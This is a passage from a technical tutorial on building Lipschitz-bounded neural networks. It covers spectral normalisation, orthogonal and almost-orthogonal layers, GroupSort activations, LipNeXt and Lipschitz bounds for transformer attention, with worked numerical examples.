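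The update multiplies whole matrices, so it takes more computation than power iteration. For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues reduce the computation by updating a random 30% of the rows at each step. Convolution kernels are small enough that the added computation is negligible. They also scale down each convolution's output to allow for overlapping patches, so the limit holds for the whole convolution and not just for the rearranged kernel.

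A residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz bound of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz, so Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1. The bound is then 1 for any number of blocks. They regularise the final layer only with ordinary weight decay, so the whole network has no preset bound.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose from 95.6% to 96.3%. Under a one-step attack of moderate strength, it rose from 76.6% to 81.8%. The second result is evidence of robustness to that attack only, since a stronger one might succeed more often.

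### One matrix under both treatments

A layer's weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) has singular values 2 and 0.5. The table shows how ten such layers change a signal of size 1 along each coordinate, ignoring activations.

| Treatment | Singular values | First coordinate after ten layers | Second coordinate after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0.5 | 1,024 | 0.00098 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.00000095 |
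| Orthogonalisation | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spectral normalisation stops the first coordinate from growing but shrinks the second to about a millionth of its size. The second coordinate's gradients shrink by the same factor during backpropagation, so the early layers learn almost nothing from that coordinate.

If each layer also swaps the two coordinates, every signal passes through the weak direction in half of the layers. After ten normalised layers, both coordinates have shrunk to 1/1,024 of their original size. The product bound of 1 is still valid, but the network is about a thousand times less sensitive than it allows. Orthogonal layers preserve length in every direction, so swapping the coordinates doesn't shrink the signal.

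Björck's method does not give the closest orthogonal matrix if it is applied directly to this matrix. One step takes the singular value 2 to 3 − 4 = −1, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Singular values above √5, or about 2.24, grow without limit. Luo and colleagues give full rank as the condition for convergence, but this simplest version also needs a limit on the initial norm. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm first solves the problem. The smaller singular value then rises from 0.25 to 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 0.9996 in six steps.

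Orthogonalisation also discards the information that the original layer gave the first coordinate four times the weight of the second. Miyato and colleagues argue that this forces a network to use features it should ignore. In their tests, widening the discriminator's last feature layer worsened results with a Parseval-type orthogonality penalty but not with spectral normalisation. At the standard width, the two methods scored almost the same on CIFAR-10, and the penalty scored higher on STL-10, a set of larger images, after the same number of updates.

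### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

Another family of penalties acts on the network's slope at chosen inputs. A Jacobian penalty adds the average of ‖J(x)‖² over the training inputs, usually with the Frobenius norm. The gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for discriminators adds the average of

(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

at random points on lines between real and generated images.

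These penalties measure the combined effect of all the layers, so they avoid the looseness of the product bound. But training must differentiate a derivative, which for the gradient penalty takes an extra forward and backward pass. Yoshida and Miyato thought the full Jacobian penalty required too much computation to be practical. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty was significantly slower than spectral normalisation and failed at high learning rates.

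These penalties, like sampled Jacobian norms, guarantee nothing at inputs where they were not evaluated. Suppose a network outputs 0 for every input near 0 and 10 for every input near 1. If 0 and 1 are the only training inputs, the Jacobian penalty is zero, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 10. *MaxGain* has the same limitation because it measures its constraint on the training data.

Training that acts only on particular inputs can still lower the global constant. Fazlyab and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had lower LipSDP bounds than networks trained normally. LipSDP, rather than the training method, proves these bounds.

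### Training with a LipSDP constraint

LipSDP can also serve as a constraint during training. It partly accounts for how layers combine, so it can allow larger weights than separate limits on each layer would. Network A, which computes |x|, has two layers of norm √2. Spectral normalisation divides each by √2 and leaves |x|/2, whose Lipschitz constant is 1/2, although the limit is 1. LipSDP's bound for network A is 1, so training under a LipSDP limit of 1 could keep |x| unchanged.

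Pauli and colleagues (2020) keep two copies of the weights. Training updates the first copy to reduce the loss. A semidefinite program moves the second to nearby weights that meet the LipSDP condition, and a further update pulls the two copies together. The second copy satisfies the chosen bound at every iteration, so a network that uses those weights is guaranteed to satisfy it. A softer version adds a multiple of the squared Lipschitz bound to the loss instead of fixing the bound in advance.

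The method solves one semidefinite program per iteration. To keep each program solvable, it fixes the matrix T of LipSDP's multipliers, for example by computing T for a network already trained on the same task. The condition remains sufficient for any T, but a poor choice makes it stricter than necessary.

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, avoid these programs by adding a barrier term to the loss,

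−ρ log det M,

where M is a matrix whose eigenvalues must all be positive for the bound to hold. As an eigenvalue approaches zero, the term grows without limit and pushes the weights back. Training has to start with weights small enough to satisfy the bound and take steps small enough not to jump over the barrier. At each step, the program factorises M layer by layer to compute the gradient. This factorisation succeeds only if the bound still holds, so the check costs nothing extra. The method can also train T along with the weights, and the paper applies it to discriminators with convolutional layers.

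### Spectral control in the optimiser

Recent work obtains a limit on the spectral norm almost for free from the optimiser. *Muon* is an optimiser whose weight updates have a fixed, small spectral norm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) builds on the observation that weight decay then becomes a strict limit. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies W by 1 − ηλ and adds an update of norm at most η. If the norm of W is at most 1/λ before the step, then afterwards it is at most

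(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

Ordinary optimisers lack this property because their updates have no fixed spectral norm. The limit may still be too high to be useful on its own. A weight decay of 0.1 allows each layer a norm of up to 10, so the product bound for ten such layers can reach ten billion.

The paper compares seven weight constraints and finds that training with the Muon optimiser gives lower Lipschitz bounds and better performance than training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The three best constraints were spectral normalisation, spectral hard cap and spectral soft cap. The two caps act mainly on singular values that are too large. For example, an exact cap at 1 would limit the norm by reducing a singular value of 2 to 1, while leaving a value of 0.5 unchanged.

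### Signs of failure

If every layer is supposed to have norm 1 but the bound still grows with depth, the training code is usually measuring the wrong norm. Miyato and colleagues normalise the kernel reshaped into a matrix. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this matrix's norm can be a third of the convolution's, so the product bound for ten layers could be 59,049 instead of 1. Underestimates from power iteration also compound with depth, but more slowly. Recomputing the layer norms after training with a method that never underestimates them gives a valid bound.

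When a penalty takes effect only at the training data, gradients are small there but larger on new inputs. Yoshida and Miyato observed this pattern in DenseNet, where the loss gradient shrank at the training images during training but grew at the test images. Comparing gradients on the two sets can reveal the problem, but similar values do not rule out steep regions elsewhere.

Underfitting shows up as poor accuracy on the training data. Gouk and colleagues trained networks to reproduce sin x + (1/5)cos 19x, which combines a slow wave with a small, rapid one. At moderate limits, the networks learned the slow wave but not the rapid one. With a limit of 1 per layer, they failed to learn even the slow wave, although sin x has Lipschitz constant 1. Gouk and colleagues suspect the optimiser is responsible. If the hidden units are ReLUs, the architecture also contributes, because a ReLU network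 whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot rise with slope 1 in one place and fall with slope −1 in another, as sin x does.

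## Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

In the previous section's example, ten layers of norm 1 shrank every signal to about a thousandth of its size, although the product bound was 1. Orthogonal layers kept the signal at full length. If the activations between them also preserve the length of small changes, every small input change reaches the output at full size, so the true constant equals the product bound.

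Requiring every singular value to be 1 need not limit the functions a network can represent. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. They prove that every weight matrix in such a network can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the network's function.

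### From free parameters to orthogonal weights

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Most methods avoid this by training an unrestricted matrix θ and using W = Φ(θ) as the layer's weights, where Φ is a formula whose result always has norm at most 1. Any standard optimiser can then train θ. Brau and colleagues point out that the program must evaluate Φ on every forward pass of training and differentiate through it on every backward pass. After training, it can usually compute W once and store it.

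Several of these formulas start from the matrix A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A always exists. Since A is skew-symmetric, xᵀAx = 0, so xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖² and (I + A)x is non-zero whenever x is. The transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors in WᵀW all commute, so they cancel to the identity and W is orthogonal.

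If A is the skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then I − A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the inverse of I + A is half of that same matrix. Their product has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Some papers swap the signs in the formula, and the same A then gives a quarter turn clockwise. If the off-diagonal entries are a and −a instead of 1 and −1, the angle is 2 arctan a, so no finite a gives a half turn.

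The matrix exponential, the basis of SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions), also turns A into an orthogonal matrix:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For the same A, exp(A) is a rotation by one radian, or about 57 degrees. A program has to cut the series off, and the truncated sum is only nearly orthogonal. Stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118, while stopping after the fifth power reduces the factor to 1.0009.

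BRO, a 2025 method based on block reflectors, uses

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

where θ has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of θ's columns and keeps the rest. The two parts are at right angles, so reversing one of them doesn't change the vector's length. If θ is the single column (1, −1), W swaps the two coordinates. The only matrix to invert is θᵀθ, which is small when θ has few columns.

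AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers), which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, needs neither an inverse nor a series. It divides the i-th column of θ by √Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of G = θᵀθ. For any x,

‖θx‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ|(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σ Dᵢxᵢ².

Replacing each xᵢ with xᵢ/√Dᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖², so the rescaled matrix never lengthens a vector.

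How close AOL comes to orthogonality depends on the columns. The columns of the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), from the previous section, are at right angles, so AOL returns the identity. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), both values of Dᵢ are 45, and the singular values become 1 and 1/3, as under spectral normalisation. Prach and Lampert report that training itself brings the weights close to orthogonal.

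The AOL formula needs the square root to guarantee a 1-Lipschitz layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) prints the formula without it. That version would turn the first of these matrices into one with singular values 0.5 and 2, which is not 1-Lipschitz.

### Convolutions in kernel space and frequency space

A convolution needs more care, because making its reshaped kernel matrix orthogonal doesn't make the convolution itself orthogonal. Kernel-space methods produce a small kernel for an ordinary convolution. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation) builds one from steps that each split the channels' signal into two orthogonal parts and shift one part by a pixel, which preserves the signal's total length. Combining 2k − 1 orthogonalised pieces gives a k × k kernel. AOL rescales the kernel channel by channel, using sums that don't depend on the image size.

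SOC also works with kernels, but the exponential of a convolution has no small kernel. The second power of a 3 × 3 convolution covers 5 × 5 pixels, and the fifth covers 11 × 11. SOC therefore applies the original convolution repeatedly and sums the terms of the exponential series for every input, during both training and inference.

Like Sedghi and colleagues' method, described earlier, frequency-space methods use the fact that a circular convolution multiplies each frequency component by its own small matrix. If all these matrices are unitary (the complex equivalent of orthogonal), the convolution is orthogonal. Cayley layers and BRO apply the formulas above to each matrix. LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−½), which sets every singular value to 1 and keeps the singular vectors.

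The resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so even after training these layers compute the convolution in frequency space, with one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per input. Storing the finished matrices avoids recomputing Φ but takes memory. For 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, while the matrices contain about 2.2 million complex numbers, even after using the symmetry between the frequencies of a real image.

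| Method | Works in | Extra work in training | Work per input after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | kernel space | repeated orthogonalisation of 2k − 1 pieces | one ordinary convolution |
| AOL | kernel space | one product of the kernel with itself | one ordinary convolution |
| SOC | kernel space | one convolution per term of the series | the same |
| Cayley | frequency space | two Fourier transforms, one matrix inverse per frequency | two Fourier transforms and stored matrices |
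| LOT | frequency space | two Fourier transforms, one inverse square root per frequency | the same as Cayley |
| BRO | frequency space | two Fourier transforms, one smaller inverse per frequency | the same as Cayley |

Real architectures also use strides, dilation (kernels with gaps) and grouped channels, which not every method supports. BCOP on its own works only at stride 1. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector built from 1-Lipschitz blocks, combines two constructions for this reason. For standard convolutions, it orthogonalises the rearranged kernel and then scales it down, because the rearranged kernel's norm can underestimate the convolution's norm by a factor of k. For one dilated layer, it uses adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), which composes an orthogonalised rearranged kernel with a BCOP kernel. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a PyTorch library that provides many of these layers through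 one interface, with support for stride, dilation, transposed convolutions and groups.

### Residual layers that contain the activation

A residual block x + g(x) can double distances even if g is 1-Lipschitz, but subtracting a suitable g instead keeps the constant at 1. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), computes

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖²,

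where σ is a ReLU or another activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the layer takes one step downhill on a convex function. Two points that go downhill on the same convex function never move apart if the step is short enough.

The proof uses LipSDP's constraint, zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit. Here v = Wd is the change in the activations' inputs when the layer's input changes by d, and z is the change in their outputs. Adding up the constraints gives zᵀv ≥ ‖z‖². The layer's outputs differ by d − τWᵀz, and

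‖d − τWᵀz‖² = ‖d‖² − 2τzᵀv + τ²‖Wᵀz‖²
≤ ‖d‖² − 2τ‖z‖² + τ²‖W‖²‖z‖²
= ‖d‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖z‖².

The last term cannot be positive for any τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖², so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs.

CPL uses the longest step the proof allows, so any underestimate of ‖W‖ can push the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. On the large random matrices in an earlier section, power iteration underestimated the norm by 3.3% on average after ten steps. An error of that size can raise the constant to 1.14.

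SLL, introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), removes this risk by replacing the single norm with AOL's column sums. In its simplest form, the layer is x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b), where D is the diagonal matrix of the Dᵢ. The proof is the same, except that it uses the AOL inequality instead of the spectral norm. The full version adds trainable weights to the sums.

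Sandwich layers place the activation between two matrices and have no residual branch. Brau and colleagues write them as Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where a version of the Cayley transform produces A and B together so that [A B] has orthonormal rows. This condition keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz even when its output is doubled to 2Aᵀσ(Bx + b). With A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (−1, 1)/√2, both as columns, the doubled layer computes |x|. Normalising the two weight matrices of network A separately gave only |x|/2.

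### Gradient attenuation under ReLU

The loss in that last example comes from the ReLU. During backpropagation, a ReLU layer sets the gradient to zero at every inactive unit, which can shrink the gradient's norm, an effect called gradient attenuation. If half the units are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all the units, the layer reduces the norm to about 71% of its previous value. After ten such layers, about 3% remains, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal.

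Suppose that every weight matrix in a network has spectral norm at most 1, and that each activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on one entry at a time. Anil and colleagues prove that if such a network has one output and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. With ReLU activations, the gradient can keep its full length only while every relevant ReLU is on, and with all of them on the network is linear. It therefore cannot compute |x|. The theorem doesn't cover CPL, which subtracts its ReLU units from a direct copy of the input. With W = 1 and no bias, a single CPL layer computes x − 2relu(x) = −|x|.

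Trained networks showed the same tension. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU classifiers with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10 on handwritten digits, but the largest Jacobian norms on the training data were closer to 8. Under tight limits, up to about 10% of the units stayed active for every training image, so they added no nonlinearity.

### GroupSort and its approximation theorem

Their alternative activation, GroupSort, divides a layer's entries into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, replaces each pair with its larger and smaller value. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so the Jacobian at any given input is a permutation matrix, and backpropagating through it preserves the gradient's norm. GroupSort is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

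Anil and colleagues compared the activations by estimating Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average outputs on the two. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz network can only underestimate this distance, so a higher estimate means the network is closer to the best possible function. The table gives their estimates of the distance between real and generated images of digits.

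| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Björck orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Orthogonal weights and a norm-preserving activation each help, but neither can replace the other. In a harder test with 128 inputs and a known distance of 1, three-layer networks reached 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin, and 1.00 with full sorting, which sorts each whole layer at once. However, Anil and colleagues found that full sorting is often harder to train.

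They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof adapts a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

- For any two points, and any two target values no further apart than the points are, some member of the family takes those values at those points.
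- The larger of any two members is also in the family, and so is the smaller.

A linear function meets the first condition. For the second, two networks run side by side and a final MaxMin sorts their two outputs.

Running networks side by side means stacking their weight matrices. Stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a matrix of spectral norm √2, but it doesn't increase the largest row sum of absolute values. The theorem therefore constrains row sums in every layer after the first, while practical networks for Euclidean certificates constrain spectral norms. Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that networks with spectral norm constraints failed to approximate in practice, but they didn't prove that such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

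*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which compares N-activations with MaxMin, observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. Their flexibility therefore remains a practical concern.

### Residual ReLU networks can approximate too

The theorem about linear networks might suggest that ReLU is unsuitable for 1-Lipschitz networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that residual layers remove the obstacle. In a CPL-type layer with two inputs, take W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and no bias. The layer then turns (x, y) into

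(x + relu(y − x), y − relu(y − x)) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)),

which is MaxMin exactly. Stacks of such layers can therefore form maxima and minima, and the Stone–Weierstrass argument applies again.

Their first theorem sets no limit on width or depth and no explicit limit on the initial linear map, which takes the input to the hidden units. It covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Earlier residual networks of this kind gave the initial map norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory doesn't show whether those networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

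The second theorem gives an explicit limit for every part. It inserts constrained linear maps between the residual layers and needs only three more hidden units than there are inputs, or 787 for a 784-pixel image. These maps can have a Euclidean norm above 1. The guarantee still holds because the proof measures the change in each block of hidden units separately and takes the largest, so copying the input into several blocks doesn't increase the measured change. The construction can require many layers because it computes the function's linear pieces one after another, and the maximum of n pieces takes n − 1 residual layers.

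Both theorems concern functions with one output, whereas a classifier has one output per class. Murari and colleagues extend the first theorem to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then exceed the 1-Lipschitz limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) explains that the argument from maxima and minima fails for several outputs because vectors, unlike numbers, have no natural order. Anil and colleagues proved the result for several outputs when the ℓ∞ norm measures both input and output changes, but Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

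### LipNeXt: training along the orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues drop the formula Φ altogether. In LipNeXt, the weights start out orthogonal and the optimiser keeps them so. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all matrices, and each update moves along this surface. If X is the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the update is

X ← X exp(Δ),

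where Δ is proportional to the learning rate and to the skew-symmetric part of −XᵀG. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is too. For a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, every update is a small further rotation.

LipNeXt uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each entry of the update by a running measure of its past size. Δ stays skew-symmetric only if Adam computes its running averages from the skew-symmetric matrix. The paper's pseudocode computes them from the projected gradient, which is generally not skew-symmetric, so an implementation that follows it literally would lose orthogonality.

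Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would take too long, but large models train with small learning rates, so Δ is small and the first few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops after the second power if the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, after the third if it is below 0.25 and after the fourth if it is below 1. It computes the full exponential only for larger updates. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

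Each truncation leaves a small error. At a norm of 0.05, stopping after the second power can stretch a vector by about 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand such steps could add 0.2% to a layer's norm, and the errors of different layers multiply. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

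Another stabiliser, Lookahead, periodically moves the weights back to halfway between their current and earlier values. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break the orthogonality constraint. The average of the identity and a quarter turn, for example, shrinks every vector to 0.71 times its length. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated updates, which in this example gives an eighth of a turn. Leaving out either stabiliser lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

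### Spatial shifts in place of convolutions

According to Brau and colleagues, no one has found an update of this kind for convolution kernels. LipNeXt doesn't need one because it moves information between pixels with shifts. Hu and colleagues justify using shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign.

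As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all lengths. The theorem does hold for a k × k kernel when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and tall. Two images that each have a single nonzero pixel, in different places, are orthogonal. A length-preserving convolution must keep them orthogonal, so the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. But if a kernel has two or more nonzero entries, some shift makes exactly one pair of them overlap, so the kernel is not orthogonal to that shifted copy.

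A LipNeXt block works in four steps:

1. It adds a learned value to each pixel position. Without it, a network that only shifts images with wrap-around has little information about where it is in the image.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, leaves the other three-quarters in place and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ.
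3. It applies another orthogonal matrix M and adds a bias.
4. It takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The second step resembles the pieces of a BCOP kernel, which also shift part of a mixed signal. The activation in the fourth step preserves gradient length. If it took the absolute value of exactly half the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin, up to a rotation before and after. Merging M and Rᵀ into one matrix means a block needs two channel-mixing products per pixel, compared with nine for a full 3 × 3 convolution.

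On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 62.2% with no channels shifted, 85.0% with a quarter shifted and 79.0% with all shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel destroys information about the original positions. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all pixels, which is also 1-Lipschitz. The optimiser handles only square matrices, so all the blocks have the same width.

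### Choosing a construction

In 2024, Prach, Brau and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of the layers then available. Murari and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that CPL-type residual layers give better results for the computation they need. It predates BRO and LipNeXt, so it no longer covers the main candidates. In a 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and radius.

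Newer figures suggest that the constructions differ less in accuracy than in the computation they need. Hu and colleagues reproduce a 2025 comparison of LOT, Cayley, Cholesky (another way to orthogonalise a matrix), SLL, SOC and BRO in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with extra generated images. At a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), the networks correctly classified and certified between 52.2% and 54.5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

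BCOP and AOL are the natural choices for a model that must run with little computation after training, because their layers then become ordinary convolutions. SOC is less suitable because it must still apply repeated convolutions. Frequency-space layers need memory that grows with image size, and their complex numbers make it hard to use fast low-precision hardware.

The choice of layer can also depend on the target radius. Among networks trained without extra images, AOL certified the most CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, with 49.0% against 45.9% for the better LipNeXt model at that radius. But AOL's clean accuracy was about ten points lower. Prach and Lampert also designed a loss function that favours large radii, so some of AOL's lead may come from the loss rather than the layer.

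For very large models, LipNeXt has the clearest advantage. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while a BRO network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. Part of this speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which raises a separate question about whether the certificates are valid.

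## Attention layers and transformers

Unlike every layer covered so far, dot-product attention, the central layer of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues identify it as the exception among standard layers. Most large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. The product bound for an ordinary transformer is infinite unless something limits the inputs to its attention layers.

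### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors x₁ to xₙ, called tokens, which may stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Learned matrices turn each token into a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values,

yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √k),

where k is the number of entries in a query and the weights for each i add up to 1. Most transformers run several such averages, called heads, side by side and combine the results.

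A self-attention layer would be linear if its attention weights were fixed. But the tokens determine both the weights and the values, so a small change to one token can shift weight between values that are far apart. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this effect is unbounded.

Two tokens with one feature each are enough to see this. Let Q, K and V all equal 1. The output for the first token is

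y₁ = (x₁e^(x₁²) + x₂e^(x₁x₂)) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂)).

At x₁ = 0, both weights are 1/2 and the slope of y₁ with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. The 1/2 comes from the first token's value. The x₂²/4 comes from the change in the weights and equals the variance of the two values.

| x₂ | y₁ when x₁ = 0 | y₁ when x₁ = 0.01 | Slope at x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.25 | 25.5 |
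| 100 | 50 | 73.1 | 2,500.5 |

Since x₂ can be any number, the slope has no upper bound. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to longer sequences, more features and every ℓp norm, provided the weight matrices are not zero. The result still holds when biases are added to the queries and keys.

### Keeping the tokens in a bounded region

If every token has length at most R, the slope can't grow forever and attention has a finite local constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for one head it is at most

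√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

The bound grows with the square root of the sequence length. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 78 for 400. Token size has a larger effect, since increasing R from 1 to 10 raises the bound for 100 tokens to about 3,500.

The square root comes from the case where all n tokens give nearly all their weight to one token. If V is the identity, moving that token by d moves every output by about d, so the whole output moves by a Euclidean distance of about √n · d. Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows as √n, up to a sequence length that the early language models BERT and GPT-2 never approach in practice. Another bound doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with R². For these models, its exponential factor alone would be around 10⁸⁶ or more.

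Castin and colleagues found that on ordinary text passages of up to 100 tokens, the Jacobian norm of BERT's attention layers grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the sequence length, so a sequence 16 times longer doubled the norm. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, the norm grew as √n, so the same increase in length would quadruple it. In the pretrained GPT-2, growth could be even faster than √n, apparently because the magnitude of the token vectors changed with sequence length.

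Transformers already contain normalisation layers that keep tokens bounded, so R depends only on the network's parameters. This bounds the Lipschitz constant of the attention layer, but not that of the normalisation before it. Castin and colleagues suggest that setting R = 1 also covers the combination of attention with RMSNorm, which divides each token by its length and rescales it. This can't be right near zero, because dividing by length sends 0.001 to 1 and −0.001 to −1. The normalisation therefore has no Lipschitz constant unless the denominator includes a small ε, which introduces a large factor into the constant, as it does in layer normalisation.

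### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues change the weights so that no restriction on the inputs is necessary. In their L2 attention, Pᵢⱼ is proportional to

exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k), with Q = K.

A distant token now gets an exponentially small weight, which more than offsets its large value. In the two-token example, the slope of y₁ with respect to x₁ is 1 − p + 2p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂)², where p is the weight on the second token. This slope never exceeds about 1.3. The general guarantee requires Q = K, because L2 attention with arbitrary query and key matrices is not Lipschitz.

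For n tokens, the proved bound on the Lipschitz constant grows roughly as log n under the ℓ∞ norm and as √n · log n under the Euclidean norm. With one-feature tokens and weights of 1, the ℓ∞ bound rises only from about 11.5 at 100 tokens to 18.7 at 1,000.

Kim and colleagues wanted an invertible attention layer, so they divided L2 attention by the bound on its Lipschitz constant. If f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the residual block y = x + f(x) is invertible, and repeating x ← y − f(x) recovers the input. *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz-constrained Self-Attention* (2021) considers L2 attention for the same reason, in generative models that must be invertible.

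The constraint only slightly worsened the test loss of a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for L2 attention and 1.029 for L2 attention divided by its Lipschitz bound. The divided version needed 16 layers to reach its best loss, compared with 8 for dot-product attention. Dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18, the most that fit on one processor.

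*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity to compute attention scores. It scales queries, keys and values to a length of at most 1 before computing the scores, so a large token can't produce a large score. It replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies each residual branch by a small learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2.

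This gives a finite but very large bound. The Euclidean bound for one attention layer contains the term 2n(n − 1)τ‖K‖/√ε, where τ multiplies the similarities and ε prevents division by zero. With 128 tokens, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight norms of 1, the term is about 390 million. Qi and colleagues aimed for stable training rather than certificates, and they guarantee the bound only at the start of training. An image classifier of this type reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate.

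### Capping weight norms throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep a transformer's bound under control during the whole of training. This is the work on weight caps and the Muon optimiser described in the section on penalties. They remove layer normalisation, cap the size of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input text) and change three other parts of the network:

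- Attention divides its scores by k instead of √k. If q, k and v now stand for the largest query, key and value, the attention function has Lipschitz bound max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), which is 1 when all three have size at most 1.
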